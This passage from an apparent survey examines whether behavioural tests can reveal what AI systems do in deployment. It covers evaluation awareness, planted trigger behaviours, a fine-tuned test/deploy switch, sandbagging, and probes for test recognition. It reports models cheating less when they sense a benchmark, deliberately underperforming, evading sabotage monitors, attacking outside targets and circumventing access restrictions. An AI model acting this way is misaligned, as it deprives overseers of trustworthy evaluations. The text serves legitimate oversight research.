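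A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but the forecast can still be useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that no test had failed. The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not hold if attackers change their approach once they see what works. The trend also comes from only ten queries, and the deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets.

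Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their more efficient estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both parts. Predicting the risk of new questions would probably be harder.

Extrapolation works if the worst failures in deployment are more extreme versions of the risks in the evaluation set. But a trigger may produce a separate group of failures. If no query in the evaluation set contains the trigger, the ten riskiest queries are all ordinary ones, and their trend doesn't show what happens when the trigger appears.

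### Planted behaviours and their controls

One experiment shows how tests designed to expose a hidden behaviour can miss it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a particular kind of statement. One model ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left tasks unfinished. Each had a control model without the planted behaviour.

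The researchers ran ten behavioural tests on all ten models and collected 100 replies per model in each test. Another AI model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour. In every test, the models with planted behaviours showed them at rates indistinguishable from their controls' rates.

With 100 replies per model, chance can produce a gap of about 14 percentage points when half the replies show the behaviour, so the tests could have missed modest differences. The models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters, and the ten tests are only a sample of what an auditor might try. Behavioural tests might therefore still separate such models, and a test with the right statement in the system prompt should do so easily.

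Kane and colleagues separated the pairs by training the models further, which goes beyond observing their replies. More replies to the same ten tests would have given more precise rates, but that would have helped separate the pairs only if the rates differed. The missing statement was a sign that nobody would review the model's replies, so these triggers depended on oversight.

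## Systems that behave differently when tested

When a behaviour's trigger depends on oversight, testing can itself keep the behaviour from appearing. Match movers don't have this problem, because filming a building doesn't make it move.

### Masking the actors

Solvers can usually handle a shot in which some things move. Suppose 300 tracks lie on a street and 40 on a man walking along it. A single camera movement explains all 300 street tracks to within a pixel. The man's tracks don't fit that movement, so they have large errors, and the artist can mask him or let RANSAC discard his tracks. This works because most of the picture is rigid, so the solver can use it to work out how a stationary point should move across the frame.

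The solver can still misplace an object that moves in certain ways. If a car drives alongside the camera at the same speed, it stays in the same place in every frame, as a distant mountain would, so the solver accepts its tracks and places it infinitely far away. A viewer can tell this is wrong when the car passes in front of a shop.

If the whole street shifted whenever a camera was running and moved back afterwards, all the tracks would agree with each other, and the solver would correctly reconstruct the street as filmed. But no amount of footage would show where the street stood the rest of the time. An evaluator may face the same difficulty with an AI system. To mask the replies that depend on signs of a test, the evaluator would need some replies that certainly don't depend on them, but every reply in an evaluation comes from a test.

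A system shows evaluation awareness when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. (Many researchers also use the term for recognising a test, even if the behaviour stays the same.) This dependence could violate two of the five assumptions, because what the evaluator measures may change between testing and use, and the errors may depend on the objectives the evaluator is trying to find.

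### Two policies with the same test record

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out when this dependence makes it impossible to identify what a system would do outside the test. He writes a policy as π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and a signal z. The signal can be anything statistically related to whether a test is under way, such as the format of a prompt. It can be unreliable, and the system doesn't have to recognise the test explicitly. The argument has three premises.

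1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, out of a much larger number that could occur.
2. The candidate policies include some that depend on z.
3. Two of the candidates act identically in every interaction the evaluator observes but differently in some others.

The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's messages, the signal and the system's replies. The messages and the signal are the same for both candidates, and by premise 3 so are the replies. Both candidates therefore produce every possible record with the same probability, and no analysis of the records can tell them apart better than chance. The evaluator learns only that the system belongs to an indistinguishability set, the counterpart of an equivalence class of reward functions. This set may include both a policy that complies everywhere and one that complies only when z indicates a test.

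The proof is short because premise 3 already assumes that a pair of lookalikes exists. Adding tests can uncover a fixed trigger, since each new prompt has some chance of containing it. But if every test carries the signal, no number of tests will reach the interactions where the two policies differ.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would quickly notice the difference, but a language model's tests have countless features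 that could play the same role.

The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. If the two are equally common and z carries I nats of information about which is under way (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the rate of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). The table applies this limit to a signal that is equally reliable in both.

| Share of correct guesses the signal allows | Information I | Maximum difference in behaviour |
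|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| 55% | 0.005 | 10 points |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51 points |
| 95% | 0.495 | 99 points |

Making tests harder to recognise therefore limits how much they can mislead us about common behaviour, but it helps less with rare behaviour. If a system does something harmful in one deployment out of 100 and never in a test, the two rates differ by only one percentage point, which even the 55% signal allows.

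### A trained switch in a small model

To show that such policies can exist in a language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. Each system prompt stated either that the model was under evaluation or that it was deployed. The model learned to answer any request with a label meaning "refuse" under evaluation and one meaning "comply" in deployment. These labels stood in for real behaviour, so the model could be trained without producing harmful text. On new requests with the same two statements, it chose the intended label 100% of the time.

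He then reworded the statements without changing their meaning. The model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%.

| Meaning of the reworded statement | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployed | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model had apparently learned to respond to the original wording rather than its meaning, since it chose "refuse" about equally often for both kinds of reworded statement. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop as evidence that test results can depend on superficial features of the signal. But a switch that depends on exact wording would also be easier to notice, because rewording one statement made two thirds of the replies lose their expected form.

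The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a policy of this kind. Santos-Grueiro also argues that because so few examples were enough, we can't rely on training to favour simpler policies without a switch. This argument is less convincing because the examples taught the switch directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often a switch would arise in training that wasn't meant to create one.

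He does not claim that behavioural tests are useless, that benchmarks are invalid or that compliant systems are deceptive. Tests can still find failures, and one failure is enough to rule out every policy that never fails. The theorem doesn't apply if the system can't make its behaviour depend on context, or if the evaluator can observe more than its replies.

### How often models recognise a test

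Researchers can check whether a model recognizes a test by asking it, reading its written reasoning or examining its internal activations. These methods often give different results. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. Its scores were above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

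Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that probes generally did better than asking the model. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 0.87, but the model's own answers were right only 51% of the time, and 40% of its replies were unusable. Recognition didn't rise steadily with size. In the Gemma 2 family, the probe's score fell from 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.59 for the largest.

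Frontier models' reasoning often includes statements that they may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At one high reasoning setting, references to being evaluated appeared in 41.1% of Apollo's samples from Astra and 27.7% of those from the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

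A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measurement | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the evaluation without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
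| Identifies the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. But asking a model may itself prompt it to think of a test, so the second row doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had recognised the evaluation while it was working.

Activations also suggest that models often recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 6.5% of turns in a behavioural audit showed signs of awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. About six in seven of the turns with clear signs therefore contained no mention of a test.

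### How much recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a system misbehaves in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises half of all tests, the measured rate is 1%, and an evaluator needs about 300 tests instead of 150 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. If it recognises 99%, the evaluator needs about 15,000, and if it recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the behaviour.

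This calculation assumes that a system is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not the test gives it an opportunity to misbehave, which may be wrong. Scenarios that create a strong incentive to misbehave are often contrived, so they may also be the easiest to recognise. A system that recognised only half of its tests could then pass all of them if that half included every test with such an incentive.

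*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, although it almost never cheated in most of the environments with planted opportunities.

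Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. In work that Donnelly and colleagues review, one group added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models, and the answers changed little. Another group altered internal activations related to testing, and the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high recognition rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model's test results are wrong.

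A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a simulation. But other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules, so a system isn't safe just because it believes nothing is real.

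Some evaluators have limited what they report or conclude when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often mentioned being tested, according to a passage from its system card quoted by Willison (2025). Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

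Measuring how evaluation awareness affects a model's choices would be more useful. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. To count, a transcript had to show internal signs of awareness connected to a choice the model made. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

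### Deliberate underperformance

A system may also do badly on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Goals in the system prompt strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour. In later tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being noticed, and Astra could do so in ways that sandbagging monitors missed. These tests don't show whether it would sandbag without the instruction.

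A system may fail a task because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), or because the prompt was poor or the tools were unsuitable. A capability estimate is still roughly a lower bound, because underperforming can't help a system solve problems beyond its ability, but its true capability may be much higher.

An improbable pattern of right and wrong answers can sometimes reveal sandbagging. Suppose a system with an ability of 1 deliberately fails 30% of items, regardless of difficulty, and every item has a discrimination of 2. An adaptive test would estimate its ability at about 0.54. A system that really had that ability would fail about one of 20 easy items with a difficulty of −1, but this one would fail about six. The check works only if deliberate failures follow a different pattern from genuine ones, which isn't guaranteed.

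### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use so closely that a system has few signs of testing to react to. OpenAI tries to do this by replaying old conversations. For Astra, the company replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge model that was shown each new transcript beside the original picked the new one as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

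Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several different models produced the original traffic, so that last comparison is imperfect. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about being graded, rewarded or monitored at almost identical rates in production and in the simulation.

When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% across all tasks. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come from tasks where Astra mentioned a test. But this check can't exclude tasks where Astra recognised a test without mentioning it.

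Realistic tests rely on the assumption that the system doesn't detect any sign of testing beyond those the evaluator has checked. The judge can't establish this because it was an older model than Astra and may have missed signs that Astra noticed. Replaying old tasks also can't cover situations that arise only once people start using the new model.

### Data from deployment

An evaluator who observes a system in real use doesn't have to simulate those conditions in a test. The evaluator can also compare how often a behaviour occurs in tests and in deployment, which measures the effect of testing if the tasks are otherwise similar. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of real uses and 0.5% of tests, the evaluator would need about 4,700 samples of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

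Deployment data show what a system does when people rely on it, but by then any harm may already have happened. The evaluator also has to assume that the monitor detects the behaviour and that the system doesn't act differently when it expects monitoring. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and this monitoring covers Astra's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers ask it to carry out sabotage tasks.

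Systems can also take real use for a test. Donnelly and colleagues studied a sample of real user conversations and found that in 9.5% of cases, an open model's reasoning suggested that someone was deliberately testing it. Some of those users may have been testing it.

### Reading internal activations

Two policies that give the same replies in every test may still compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro shows that recording a system's internal states could then tell the policies apart. To rely on this, the evaluator has to assume that the difference appears in the recorded activations and that the tool used to analyze them interprets them correctly.

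Donnelly and colleagues tested this second assumption on a model with 27 billion parameters. They trained it to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They could then use the sign as a label to check other tools against. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of replies normally and in 94% when they told the model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated.

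They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. The best of ten linear probes had a median score of 0.66 across four benchmarks. Given one reply with the sign and one without, a probe with that score ranks them correctly about two times in three. The best readout from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, scored 0.72, and an activation oracle scored 0.63. On one of the benchmarks, all three scored close to chance.

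The researchers consider this an easy case because their model relied on obvious cues. But the sign may not capture every way a model recognizes a test. It tended to appear when a prompt looked like an exam question, not when the tester's intentions seemed suspicious. Some of the tools' errors may therefore occur because the tools detect something different from what the sign indicates.

Even an accurate probe shows only that a model contains information about testing, not that it uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers can change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and co-authors trained a model to add type annotations to computer code only during evaluations. When they adjusted its activations, it behaved in a test as it would have with real users. Anthropic tried inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos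 Preview. An evaluator who uses this method has to assume that the adjustment stops the model from recognising a test without changing anything else that affects the behaviour.

### Trained self-report

A system that conceals its objective may also lie when asked about it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make such lies less likely by training GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors. They used 770 short conversations in which the model answered a question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct.

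Next, they gave the model an ordinary task along with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book flights only with a particular airline, even though that airline's flights cost far more. When the researchers questioned the model afterwards, they could detect hidden objectives from its answers with an F1 score of 0.98. A score of 1 would mean that they found every hidden objective and raised no false alarms. Without the additional training, the score was 0 because the model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

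The hidden objectives were in the model's instructions, so it only had to report something it could read. A system that acquired an objective in training may be unable to describe it accurately. To use this method on such a system, we have to assume that it can identify its learned objectives and that its honesty about mistakes extends to them. The system could also recognise the questioning as a test. The training didn't seem to change the behaviour under study, since the model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before.

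### Knowledge of training

Developers also know how they made a system. Santos-Grueiro's theorem requires candidate policies that agree in tests and differ elsewhere, and this knowledge might make some of them implausible. For example, a model that learned during training how evaluations work may score better on safety tests without ever mentioning evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen. Developers can search the training data for material about evaluations, but an outsider who sees only the model's replies cannot.

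Training records can also show whether a system could have learned a particular test. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built a test of how models respond to warnings and access restrictions. Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cannot have learned the answers to that test, though it may have learned to recognise tests in general.

An evaluator who infers objectives from this kind of evidence has to assume that the records are complete and that someone understands how training shapes behaviour. In CoinRun, an evaluator could use such records to see that moving the coin is a test worth running, but not to determine whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or to run right.
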